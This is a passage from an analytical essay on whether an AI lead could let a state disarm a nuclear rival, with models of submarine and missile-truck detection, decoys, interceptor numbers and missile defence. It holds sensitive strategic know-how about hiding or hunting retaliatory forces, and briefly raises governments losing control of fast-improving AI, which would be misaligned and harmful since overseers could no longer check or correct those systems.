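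His own estimates suggest that stopping a missile can cost far more than the price of an interceptor, even if AI makes interceptors cheaper. He thinks AI could bring a ground-based interceptor down to about $3 million. The silo that holds it costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labor and materials, and he does not expect AI research to reduce that cost much. He suggests keeping interceptors in batteries to spread the expense. He estimates that interceptors in orbit could cost about $100,000 each before launch costs, but at any moment nearly all of them would be too far from a given missile launch site to help, so the leader would need thousands of interceptors for each missile.

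A tenfold saving by the mid-2030s is therefore possible but optimistic, and Pimpale gives little reason to expect the hundredfold saving in his example. His argument must also account for more than one opponent. He notes that if China struck the United States, it might have to deal with British and French weapons too, although he is unsure that either country would honor its promise to NATO. An American strike on China would badly frighten Russia and leave its arsenal intact.

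### Whether the laggard's costs would stay the same

Pimpale's calculation assumes that the laggard goes on paying the old price for its missiles. To relax that assumption, let a be the factor by which AI cuts the leader's costs and b the factor by which it cuts the laggard's. The ratio, which started at 10, becomes

r = 10b / a

If the leader's costs fall tenfold and the laggard's do not fall, the ratio of the leader's costs to the laggard's is 1. If the laggard's costs also fall threefold, the ratio is 3. Even if the leader's costs fall a hundredfold, the ratio is still 1 if the laggard's fall tenfold. However good the leader's AI becomes, it endangers the deterrent only if it is far ahead of the laggard's.

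The size of an AI lead depends on how well the leader can keep its AI to itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it can. A laggard might learn from the outputs of the leader's model and, if that were not enough, steal the model. They put AI companies at about level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, where only the highest level would stop a determined theft attempt by a major state. They also question whether any single advance would be decisive. If AI improves in many small steps, a state with AI at capability level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

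Pimpale put the American AI lead over China at about seven months in 2026. He thinks the leading AI companies stay close largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, and he expects governments to stop this once they treat AI as a matter of national security. A lead could then compound. But a country seven months behind would get most of the same savings from AI seven months later. China also has more industrial capacity than the United States, so it could be behind in AI and still build missiles more cheaply.

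Russia fits Pimpale's assumption better. It has no significant AI industry and cannot make advanced chips. He expects its military to avoid depending on American or Chinese services and to use freely available models that are several years old. Those models might still help a lot with designing decoys and missiles. But if AI progress were fast, a lag of several years could keep b close to 1 while a kept rising.

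For such a state, Pimpale's warning about the long run is persuasive. He argues that earlier arms races ended because both sides found them too expensive and agreed to limits. An AI leader would find each round of the race cheaper than the last, so it would have less reason to stop. The laggard could protect itself for some years by building more silos, submarines and mobile launchers, which Pimpale accepts is fairly simple, but the same protection would cost it more and more.

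### How long the laggard would have

Cheap weapons threaten a deterrent only if they arrive before the countermeasures. Winter-Levy's comparison between the speed of AI progress and the speed of adaptation can be made more exact by dividing each into parts. Let f be the time the leader needs to turn a breakthrough into a working force, d the delay before the laggard notices, and c the time the laggard needs to respond. The laggard is vulnerable for

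d + c − f

years, or not at all if the result is zero or less.

Suppose a visible project such as a satellite network takes four years to build. If the laggard notices after one year and needs two to respond, its response is ready a year before the network is finished. Now suppose the leader only gets better at analyzing data it already collects. The new software is in use within six months, but the laggard does not learn of it until three years after work began. If it again needs two years to respond, it is vulnerable for four and a half years. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a gain in intelligence analysis could be more dangerous than a much larger construction program.

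Pimpale's estimates suggest that building physical forces would be slow. He thinks a state with a sufficient AI lead could become able to disarm its rival in two to five years. But he also estimates that missile defense alone would take three to five years to build, which makes two years hard to believe for any plan that relies on it. Even with very capable AI, researchers would have to wait for the results of physical experiments. Factories depend on practical knowledge that workers have never written down, and the pace of rocket launches would limit how quickly anything reached orbit.

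The leader would also have to choose whether to build up secretly or openly. A secret buildup gives the laggard no reason to prepare, and the leader could disguise orbiting weapons as something harmless, such as a data center in space. A surprise attack in peacetime would catch mobile launchers in their garrisons and most submarines in port. But espionage might expose the secret plan, and the plan can succeed only through an actual nuclear attack. An open buildup could persuade the laggard to give in without a fight, but it would also give the laggard years to prepare.

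Pimpale considers missile defense essential to his scheme, because some weapons will always survive the first strike, but he concedes that a defense on this scale would be nearly impossible to hide. An attacker must therefore either give warning by building a strong defense or go without one and destroy nearly every weapon in a surprise strike. Pimpale replies that the leader, with better AI, could answer each countermeasure faster than the laggard could devise the next. That is plausible for software and designs, but less so for tunnels and launchers, which the laggard would build about as fast as the leader.

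States that fall behind do not always respond promptly. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet navy was somewhat slow to change its submarines and how it used them between the 1960s and the 1980s, which gave the Americans an advantage in tracking them, but never a large enough one for a splendid first strike.

### If AI improved within months

The hardest case for the laggard is a rapid takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. Lalwani and Winter-Levy agree that this could change their conclusions, but they still expect several things to slow the leader down. AI would remain subject to the laws of physics. Geist argues that some of the problems may be too hard for any computer to solve, although Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. The leader's military would also have to test new systems, rewrite its plans and retrain its people.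 It would have to prepare thousands of coordinated steps without alarming the laggard into firing first.

Political leaders might hesitate to risk nuclear war even if the armed forces were ready for it. Winter-Levy observes that governments know what such a war would look like, but nobody knows how bad life would be if a rival won the AI race. A president would therefore have good reason to wait before risking nuclear war to prevent a rival from winning.

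The best reply is that most of these delays would affect the laggard too. Its officials would have to understand what had happened, agree on a response, fund it and build it, all with worse AI and less information than the leader. The leader could wait. If its advantage were still growing, a strike that was too uncertain this year might look safe in three years. Slow institutions would then only postpone the danger, and the extra time would help the laggard only if it had enough AI and industry to use it.

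The leader might not have to attack. It could reveal enough of its capability to convince the laggard that retaliation would fail, and then make demands. A president who would never order a disarming strike might be willing to benefit from the laggard's fear of one. But the laggard would have to believe the claim. The leader could not prove that it could find every submarine without showing how, and that would help the laggard hide them. A government that expected to lose its independence if it gave in might well decide that the leader was bluffing.

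Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rapid takeoff makes it less certain that any state would hold the advantage. A government has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls its AI, and the faster AI systems improve one another, the less time people have to check that the systems still work as intended. This is a serious reason for a leader not to rush, but the laggard would be in danger whether or not the leader kept control of its AI.

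### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest thing to a strategic monopoly in modern history was the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It lasted from August 1945, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The United States did not come to dominate the Soviet Union in those four years. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by supplying the city from the air.

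Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. These political and moral reasons held even though the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. An AI leader facing a nuclear rival would have the same reasons for restraint and would also fear that its untested plan would fail. In this respect, the monopoly is quite strong evidence that a technological advantage does not turn into dominance by itself.

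The comparison is weaker in other respects. The United States had few bombs for most of its four-year monopoly and would have had to deliver them by slow aircraft, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The monopoly therefore did not give Washington the means to impose its will. Pimpale dates US nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm the other side, to a brief period in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union already had some bombs. Washington did not attack then either, so the evidence for restraint is somewhat stronger than the monopoly years alone would suggest. But this evidence comes from one democratic government, and another state with the same opportunity might behave differently.

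Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system might help its owner build the next one and so extend its lead. That lead would also strengthen conventional forces, intelligence and industry. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, American leaders had to choose between nuclear war and an airlift, but a country with an AI lead would probably have many options in between.

The American nuclear monopoly ended so quickly partly because Soviet spies had obtained the bomb's design. Theft of AI models could close a lead in the same way, and a stolen model would be useful sooner than a bomb design if the thief had enough chips to run it. But most American officials were surprised by how soon the Soviet test came. An AI leader that could follow its rival's progress month by month would know roughly how long its lead would last, and would feel more pressure than they did to use it before it disappeared.

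## Whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles

Before an AI leader could use a temporary advantage to disarm a rival, it would have to find the rival's weapons. Silos, ports and airfields do not move, so the leader already knows where they are. Missile submarines at sea and missile trucks that have left their garrisons are harder to find. If the leader missed even a few of these, the rival could destroy several of the leader's cities.

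### The arithmetic of a splendid first strike

A splendid first strike has to destroy every weapon that could retaliate. If the attacker has n targets, and each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that no target survives is

p^n

| Chance of destroying each target | 20 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
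| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets has about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. In Tan's formula for a first strike, if the strike has a cost of 10 and failure brings damage of 1,000, the prize would have to be worth about 1,760 to justify attacking at those odds. Raising the chance for each target to 99.9 percent lowers the required prize to about 116.

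An attacker has to find each target and hit it, and extra warheads help only with hitting. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of correctly locating each of 100 targets, and each warhead works 90 percent of the time, two warheads per target give a 13 percent chance of destroying all 100, and three give 33 percent. No number of warheads can raise that chance above 37 percent, because every warhead aimed at the wrong location will miss. Better detection by AI could therefore matter more than a larger arsenal.

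To get around this arithmetic, Pimpale has the attacker strike in peacetime, when only a handful of submarines at sea are in unknown positions. With five submarines to find and a 90 percent chance of destroying each, the attacker would destroy all five 59 percent of the time. A surprise attack in peacetime therefore requires much less capable AI than an attack during a crisis, when the missile trucks have dispersed and more submarines have sailed.

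The formula also assumes that failures are unrelated. Suppose an AI system has learned to recognize missile trucks by the heat of their engines, and the laggard develops a cover that hides the heat. The system would then miss every covered truck. Shared failures like this make a failed attack much worse for the attacker, because dozens of weapons survive instead of one. They can also make complete success more likely. In the extreme case, where all 100 attacks succeed or fail together, a 99 percent chance of destroying each target is also a 99 percent chance of destroying all of them.

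The attacker could not easily learn which situation it was in. If its AI found all 1,000 trucks in exercises, and the AI's errors were independent, the attacker could be 95 percent confident that the AI misses fewer than about three trucks in a thousand. But the exercises would not test the AI against a deception that the laggard was saving for a war.

### How far sonar can hear

Radar finds ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them, but Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that seawater is almost opaque to those waves. Low-frequency sound travels much farther, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. A submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, which gives it time to leave.

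Passive sonar has a short range against a submarine that is carefully avoiding detection. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometers wide and leads from the East China Sea to the Pacific. An American ship towing a line of underwater microphones would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometers and a fast one at 3 to 49. A large array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometers and a fast one at 50 to 90. Missile submarines move slowly on patrol, so the estimates for slow submarines are the relevant ones. Ranges are usually shorter in shallow water.

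The ranges at which submarines can be heard seem to be shrinking. Submarines have become so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Shipping has also made the sea louder. In the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines, background noise has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in sound intensity. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) used simulations of the North Atlantic and the western Pacific to show that warming also shortens the range of acoustic detection in most areas.

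### Magnetic sensors, radar, lasers and drones

A submarine's steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect the distortion from about a kilometer away. Physicists are developing quantum magnetometers, which use quantum effects to measure magnetic fields. City St George's, in *AI drone ships new sensors could leave submarines few places hide ocean*, expects them to be orders of magnitude more sensitive than current detectors. But the distortion weakens with the cube of distance. In an MIT thesis, Coy (2025) calculates that a tenfold gain in sensitivity would little more than double the range. A thousandfold gain would extend it from one kilometer to ten, and the aircraft would still have to fly that close to a submarine without knowing where it was. A more sensitive detector would also be easier to fool with a decoy.

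A moving submarine leaves a wake that can spread upward and slightly change the pattern of surface waves. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes along a satellite's path into one detailed image, can sometimes detect this change through cloud and at night. Many talented people in the United States and the Soviet Union worked on the method from the 1970s onward. It works best on fast, shallow submarines in light winds. Stefanick finds no evidence that it can reliably detect a missile submarine that stays slow and deep.

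Lidar measures the reflections of laser pulses, and Chinese scientists have proposed a satellite that would use it to study the upper ocean. The satellite would pass over the sea at about 7 kilometers a second. Stefanick estimates that detecting a submarine would take about three pulses across its 10-meter-wide hull, or roughly 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule per pulse, that would require a two-kilowatt laser, which looks possible to build, since it has about a fifth of the power of the smallest laser weapons. The bigger problems are that clouds cover the Taiwan Strait between half and almost four-fifths of the time, that light fades quickly with depth, and that anything else 10 meters across would look like a submarine.

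Underwater drones could bring sensors closer to submarines. *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, from the Center for Maritime Strategy, suggests that AI might eventually coordinate swarms of these drones to find and follow missile submarines. However, a small drone has too little energy to follow a nuclear-powered submarine for months, so another would have to take over. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal one another over 10 kilometers, which is generous because a signal that loud might alert the submarine. Even at that spacing, covering 10 million square kilometers of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

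An AI leader with automated factories might be able to afford 100,000 drones, so cost alone does not rule this out. The number needed also falls with the square of the distance over which the drones can signal, so about 11,000 would be enough if they could communicate quietly over 30 kilometers. But American patrol areas cover tens of millions of square kilometers, and a rival would notice thousands of drones arriving and could start disabling them.

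### What AI adds to weak signals

The best argument that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles is that it could combine evidence too weak to be useful on its own. Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours a system that merges sonar, magnetic readings, radar images, intercepted messages and reports from spies. A faint noise on one microphone means little by itself, but it could indicate a submarine if there were also a slight magnetic disturbance and a possible wake along the same path.

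Statistics limits how much combining sensors can help AI find submarines. When sensors receive the same signal with independent noise, combining N of them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of the square root of N. If the signal at each sensor is a tenth as strong as the noise, 100 sensors raise the ratio to one. If it is a thousandth as strong, that takes a million sensors. Neighboring sensors also pick up the same passing tanker, so their noise is not fully independent. And if the submarine's sound never reaches the sensors, no AI system can find it in their data, however intelligent the system is.

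False alarms are another limit. For example, a network that checks for submarines a million times an hour, and falsely reports one in every 100,000 checks, would produce 240 false alarms a day, while the rival might have only five submarines at sea. Making the system less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but also miss more submarines. AI should help most by providing better classifiers, which would improve this trade-off. But Stefanick notes that software that links separate detections into tracks can fail once false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power.

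Two recent assessments agree that gains in submarine detection will be modest. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) concludes that, of the technologies analysts most often fear, only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and he calls that improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary. In a related talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explains that quantum sensors do not address the problems that now limit detection, and that lidar and other sensors in space would need advances far beyond what seems plausible. Stefanick adds that neural networks have worked best on sonar when engineers combined them with knowledge of ocean physics, and that they still perform worse when the signal is weak.

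Both judgments rest on published research, so a secret program could be further ahead. They are also mostly about using AI to analyze sonar data, whereas Aschenbrenner expects AI to invent new sensors. Winter-Levy concedes that nobody can rule out such inventions. A new sensor would still need to detect some physical signal from the submarine that travels far through water, and decades of well-funded searching have found none better than sound.

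### How much a modest improvement would matter

Even gradual gains can be dangerous. Stefanick gives an example in which ten American attack submarines, which are built to hunt other vessels, search for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometers of sea, roughly the area where he expects either Russia or China to hide theirs. Each attack submarine travels at 10 kilometers an hour and detects anything within 10 kilometers on either side. The hunters know which fifth of the area each target is in, so two of them search each fifth. If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would cover the whole area in 63 days.

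But a moving submarine can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so the search becomes a matter of chance. The probability of having found a given submarine after t days is

1 − e^(−t/63)

and raising this to the fifth power gives the chance of having found all five. Stefanick puts that chance at about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180. The table applies the same formula to sonar with a longer range.

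| Detection range | All five found in 10 days | In 60 days | In 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | under 1% | 10% | 77% |
| 20 km | under 1% | 45% | 98% |
| 100 km | 32% | over 99% | over 99% |

If AI doubled sonar range, the chance of finding all five submarines within two months would rise from 10 to 45 percent. That could matter a great deal in a long conventional war, but it would hardly help an attacker who had to find them all within days. Even with a tenfold gain, that attacker would fail about two times in three.

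The assumptions favor the hunters, who have no false alarms, know the patrol areas, and are not being hunted themselves. They would have to trail each submarine they found until they had found the last, since sinking the first would warn the others. Assigning ten attack submarines to hunt Russia's missile submarines and ten to hunt China's would take about 40 percent of the 50 the United States had in 2022. A rival hunting American missile submarines would have at least ten times as much water to search, so a 180-day search would take about five years.

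### When the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines

The Cold War shows that a navy can sometimes avoid this search. Green's point that the United States tracked Soviet submarines better than outside scholars realized builds on *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, his 2015 article with Austin Long. Winter-Levy, drawing on their work, told 80,000 Hours that the Americans benefited from technology and geography. Soviet submarines were noisier, and they had to pass through narrow waters, most famously between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic.

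American attack submarines could wait near a Soviet port and follow a missile submarine as it left. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." He said the navy could have seriously damaged the Soviet missile submarine force at very short notice. This is strong evidence that submarines are not always safe, although a retired commander may remember his fleet's performance as better than it was. He was also describing the navy's ability to follow submarines, and the navy never had to try sinking all of them at once.

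Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so a trailing submarine has to maneuver to work out the target's distance, and it needs to be faster than the target while staying quiet. Russia's newest submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. China's are probably louder, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough to be found with high certainty once a crisis had begun.

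Geography also affects how easily each nuclear power's submarines can be found. Cote (2019) warns against generalizing about submarine survivability, because it depends on whose submarines they are and who is looking for them. American submarines hide in the open Atlantic and Pacific. Russia and China keep theirs in bastions near home, where a hunter has to get past aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. If the defender's sensors are twice as likely per day to detect the hunter as the hunter is to detect its target, the defender will detect the hunter first two times out of three. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a suspected follower past those sensors.

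For these reasons, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that a state can use new sensors and drones more cheaply to protect submarines near its own coast than to hunt them near someone else's. His argument is convincing for rivals with similar technology, and he expects the United States, Russia and China to improve in parallel. But if one state gained a large AI lead, the lagging state's defensive sensors might no longer detect the leader's newest submarines and drones, even though it would still have the advantages of distance and noisy water.

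Several states are trying to get better at finding submarines. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) describes plans by Australia, Britain and the United States to use AI on sonar data to hunt for Chinese submarines. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, calls China's own program arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) reports that China is building a network with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces practiced sharing submarine-hunting data in real time near Vladivostok. A drill between partners is weak evidence that the network could follow a missile submarine whose crew was trying to evade it.

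### How far a missile truck can drive

Missile trucks are easier to detect than submarines, because satellites can see the roads they use, but that information soon goes out of date. The distance a truck may have moved depends on its speed and on three delays: the time since a satellite last saw it, the time needed to analyze the image and order an attack, and the flight time of the missile. If these add up to t hours and the truck drives at v kilometers an hour, it could be anywhere in an area of

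π(vt)²

Suppose the truck can travel at 40 kilometers an hour in any direction, and a nuclear warhead destroys any truck within 5 kilometers. The table shows how many warheads the attacker would need to cover the whole area the truck could have reached, ignoring gaps and overlaps.

| Time since last seen | Analysis and orders | Missile flight | Area | Warheads per truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 10 min | 30 min | 14,000 km² | 178 |
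| 60 min | 1 min | 30 min | 11,600 km² | 147 |
| 10 min | 1 min | 30 min | 2,350 km² | 30 |
| 10 min | 1 min | 10 min | 620 km² | 8 |
| 0 min | 1 min | 10 min | 170 km² | 2 |

AI that cuts the analysis from ten minutes to one makes little difference by itself. More frequent satellite passes and missiles fired from close to the target matter much more. At 178 warheads per truck, destroying 100 trucks would take more warheads than all the nuclear powers have. At eight per truck, the attacker would need about 800, less than half of what the United States has deployed. An attacker whose missiles could receive a new aim point in flight would need fewer still.

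AI could also shrink the area by predicting where a truck is likely to be. Analysts already have more satellite images and intercepted signals than they can review, and China displays its launchers in parades, so Winter-Levy considers this a natural task for machine learning. A system with data on the roads, the bridges too weak for a loaded launcher and the habits of each unit might rule out nine-tenths of the area. That would cut the number of warheads needed from 178 to 18 without any new satellites. AI therefore looks much more useful against trucks than against submarines.

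Darkness and cloud also hide missile trucks from ordinary cameras. A research plan in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) identifies these as crucial gaps in tracking mobile missiles, and it identifies radar satellites as the most promising way to close them. A country that led in AI and could launch satellites cheaply might close these gaps sooner than its rival expected.

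### Nets, decoys and faster trucks

The laggard would have several simple responses. Thomas MacDonald, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has studied the contest between hiders and finders of mobile missiles since his doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*. Describing this work to 80,000 Hours, Lalwani said the laggard could cover stretches of road with netting, build decoy vehicles or, in a crisis, attack the satellites and move its missile trucks through the resulting gaps in coverage. Winter-Levy added that the trucks could drive faster.

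In the example above, doubling the trucks' speed to 80 kilometers an hour quadruples the area. Each truck then requires 31 warheads instead of eight, so attacking 100 trucks takes about 3,100, well over the number the United States has deployed. At the original speed, adding two convincing decoys for each truck raises the total from about 800 to about 2,400.

Netting instead deprives the attacker of data. Satellite images can show a truck entering a covered stretch of road, but not whether it is still there or which exit it took. AI could estimate the odds, and the attacker could bomb every exit, but a long enough network of covered roads would make the truck's position as uncertain as it was before satellites could track it. Attacking satellites is riskier, since the leader could take it as the start of a war.

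The 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses as an example of technological dominance, also shows how hard mobile missiles are to find. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles for weeks, but the US Air Force's own postwar survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Decoys and ordinary trucks had confused the pilots. *Calculating the Utility of Attacks Against Ballistic Missile Transporter-Erector-Launchers* (Shaver and Mesic, 1995), written for the Air Force, called attention to the need for better ways of attacking such vehicles. Control of the sky was not enough to hunt them successfully in 1991, but sensors have improved enormously since then, so the failure is weak evidence of what AI could do now.

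All this protects only trucks on the move. Russia and China normally keep theirs in garrison, so a laggard would have to disperse some of its trucks before it had clear warning of an attack.

### Lieber and Press's models

The most prominent models of a disarming strike predate recent progress in AI. In 2006 Lieber and Press simulated a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces. They assumed the attack came in peacetime, with Russia's missile trucks in garrison and its submarines in port or under American surveillance, and that Russia did not launch its missiles before the American warheads landed. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying the entire force. Lieber and Press acknowledged that the outcome of a real attack would be much less certain.

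Pimpale, who is sympathetic to their argument, calls several of the assumptions optimistic. The most important ones concern what Russia would be doing on the day of the strike, which the attacker cannot control. If nine trucks had been out on exercise in the forest, nine missiles could have survived an otherwise perfect strike. The model still shows that a large arsenal can be vulnerable if its owner is careless, even without a breakthrough in detection.

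A secret American government study had reached a similar conclusion in 1983. According to Pimpale, it found that under generous assumptions the accurate new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. If failures were independent, an attacker would need a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each silo to have even a 50 percent chance of destroying them all.

In 2017 Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy and sensing were eroding deterrence, using North Korea to illustrate how satellites and drones could watch most of the roads that a mobile missile launcher might use. But Russia is about 140 times as large as North Korea and has much stronger air defenses, so drones that could patrol North Korea might not survive over Russia. Even a sensor that can see a road may also fail to distinguish a launcher from other trucks. Their results are therefore a serious warning to small nuclear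 powers but a weaker one to Russia and China.

### Whether AI helps deception more

Edward Geist's "fog of war machine" would use AI to deceive an attacker. In 2019, he and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal suggested that deception might turn out to be AI's "killer app" in war, because AI is very good at producing convincing fakes. If they are right, the same progress that helps the leader search for weapons would help the laggard hide them.

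Underwater, the laggard can imitate a submarine by playing a recording of one through a loudspeaker, and shallow water removes many of the high-frequency details that would expose the fake. Stefanick describes a Russian drone, the Surrogat, whose makers say it can travel 1,400 kilometers while imitating a submarine. If a hunter met a false contact every ten hours of searching and took five hours to check it, its search would take about 50 percent longer. AI could make the recordings respond more realistically, but Stefanick doesn't expect the improvement to be revolutionary, since a simple recording already works fairly well.

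On land, decoys are less reliable against a rich opponent. Suppose the laggard builds nine decoys for every real truck, and the leader's AI correctly identifies 99 percent of the real trucks but mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for real ones. The leader would attack about 1.9 vehicles for each real truck, and almost half of those vehicles would be decoys. It would waste many warheads but still hit almost every real truck it had found. Decoys protect the real trucks only if they exhaust the attacker's arsenal or make its government too unsure to attack. Concealment is more dependable because the attacker never aims at the hidden truck.

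To work, a deception also has to match everything else the leader can observe. An inflatable launcher might fool a camera, but it would not have the right weight, radio traffic or fuel deliveries. The laggard would have to guess which signs the leader's AI was checking, and the leader would probably be better at detecting inconsistencies than the laggard was at avoiding them. Geist and Blumenthal's argument is therefore stronger underwater, where the leader often has only one kind of evidence, than on land, where it can compare several.

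The leader might not have to see through the deception if it could read the laggard's messages. Winter-Levy mentioned that AI might help a state hack the systems its rival uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. A submarine can limit this danger by receiving orders without replying, so that even its headquarters knows only roughly where it is. Missile trucks are more exposed, because somebody has to arrange their fuel, guards and cleared roads in advance.

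## Whether AI can block retaliation through missile defence or attacks on command systems

Even a very good disarming strike might miss a submarine at sea or a few missile trucks in a forest. The attacker could still escape retaliation by shooting down any missiles the victim launched, or by preventing the launch order from reaching the crews. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that she and Winter-Levy see each of these as a separate way to undermine a second strike, but an attacker could also use them together.

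### Four tasks in half an hour

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. In that time the defender has to detect the launch, track the missile, work out which object in space is the warhead, and hit it. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study of American defenses against North Korea, divides the flight into three phases. The missile's engines burn brightly during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for most of the flight, and in the last minute it falls through the atmosphere to its target.

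Missile detection and tracking already work fairly well. Infrared satellites can spot the heat of a missile's engines within a minute of launch, and radars then follow the missile. AI could combine their readings faster, but the satellites still can't detect the missile until it climbs above any clouds, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

Picking out the warhead is much harder. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead, together with the spent rocket stage and other debris. The rival can also hide the warhead inside one of the balloons. An interceptor's own sensors first detect these objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and cannot distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds.

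AI is good at classifying objects, so it might help missile defence most by telling warheads from decoys. For example, it might detect that a balloon with a warhead inside cools more slowly than an empty one, or wobbles differently. But the rival designs both the warheads and the decoys. It can vary the temperature, shape and motion of the empty balloons, and test some of these tricks indoors, where nobody can collect data on them. The rival could also blind the sensors. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometers up would create a cloud of ionized gas more than 400 kilometers wide, and the main American tracking radars could not follow objects behind it.

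The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for hitting warheads in space. They destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, and the military timed the successful tests so that sunlight would make the target easy to see. It has never tested the system against several missiles at once. The military would fire at least four interceptors at each object it could not rule out as a warhead, so a single missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing balloons could use up all 44. If AI correctly ruled out nine of the ten balloons, the 44 interceptors would be enough for five such missiles, but Russia has 324 intercontinental missiles.

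A report by the American Physical Society concludes that American missile defenses are unlikely to become reliable within 15 years, even against a small North Korean attack. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected that conclusion when the report's first edition came out, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Neither assessed what a much more advanced AI could do.

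### Why interceptors in orbit have to be so numerous

A defender can avoid the decoy problem by hitting the missile during the boost phase, before it releases its warheads and decoys. An interceptor on land or at sea would usually have to start within about 500 kilometers of the point where it hits the missile. Missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China would be out of reach, so the defender would need interceptors in orbit to stop them.

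Interceptors in low orbit cannot stay above one place. In the American Physical Society's calculation, an interceptor moving at 4 kilometers a second could reach a slow-burning missile about 1,000 kilometers away. A circle of that radius covers less than 1 percent of the area the interceptors pass over, so at any given moment more than 99 percent of them would be too far away to reach the missile. The table shows how many the United States would need in orbit to have at least one within reach of every missile.

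| North Korean attack | Firing automatically | Allowing 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| 4 liquid-fuel missiles | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid-fuel missiles require more interceptors because their engines burn for about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the liquid-fuel model. The area that an interceptor can reach grows with the square of the time it has, so the number needed is roughly proportional to

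1 / (latest time for a hit − time when the interceptor fires)²

AI could reduce the number of interceptors needed by shortening the time before they are fired. The study assumes that interceptors are fired 45 seconds after a solid-fuel missile is launched and must hit it by 165 seconds, which gives them 120 seconds to reach it. The first 30 seconds are spent waiting for the missile to clear the clouds, and the next 15 working out where it is heading. If AI made the second step instantaneous, the interceptors would have 135 seconds, and the number needed for one missile would fall from 1,600 to about 1,300. Letting the AI fire without human approval would save more, since a 30-second pause to decide raises the number from 1,600 to 3,600. But *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) points out that a system that leaves no time for a decision might attack a peaceful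 space launch.

A rival can shorten the time available for interception by building missiles that burn out faster. Stein and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. Even if the leader's AI acted instantly, interceptors would then have about 65 seconds to reach the missile, and the number needed to stop it would rise to about 5,500. This simple change would more than cancel the leader's gains from AI, although the rival would need years to replace its missiles.

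A submarine is especially hard to defend against because it can fire all its missiles from one spot. Russia's newest class of submarine carries 16. If they burned like North Korea's solid-fuel missile, stopping them would take about 26,000 interceptors. The interceptors would also need different orbits from those in the American Physical Society's constellation. That constellation covers latitudes up to about 45 degrees, and a submarine in the Barents Sea would be at around 70 degrees or higher.

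### From Brilliant Pebbles to Golden Dome

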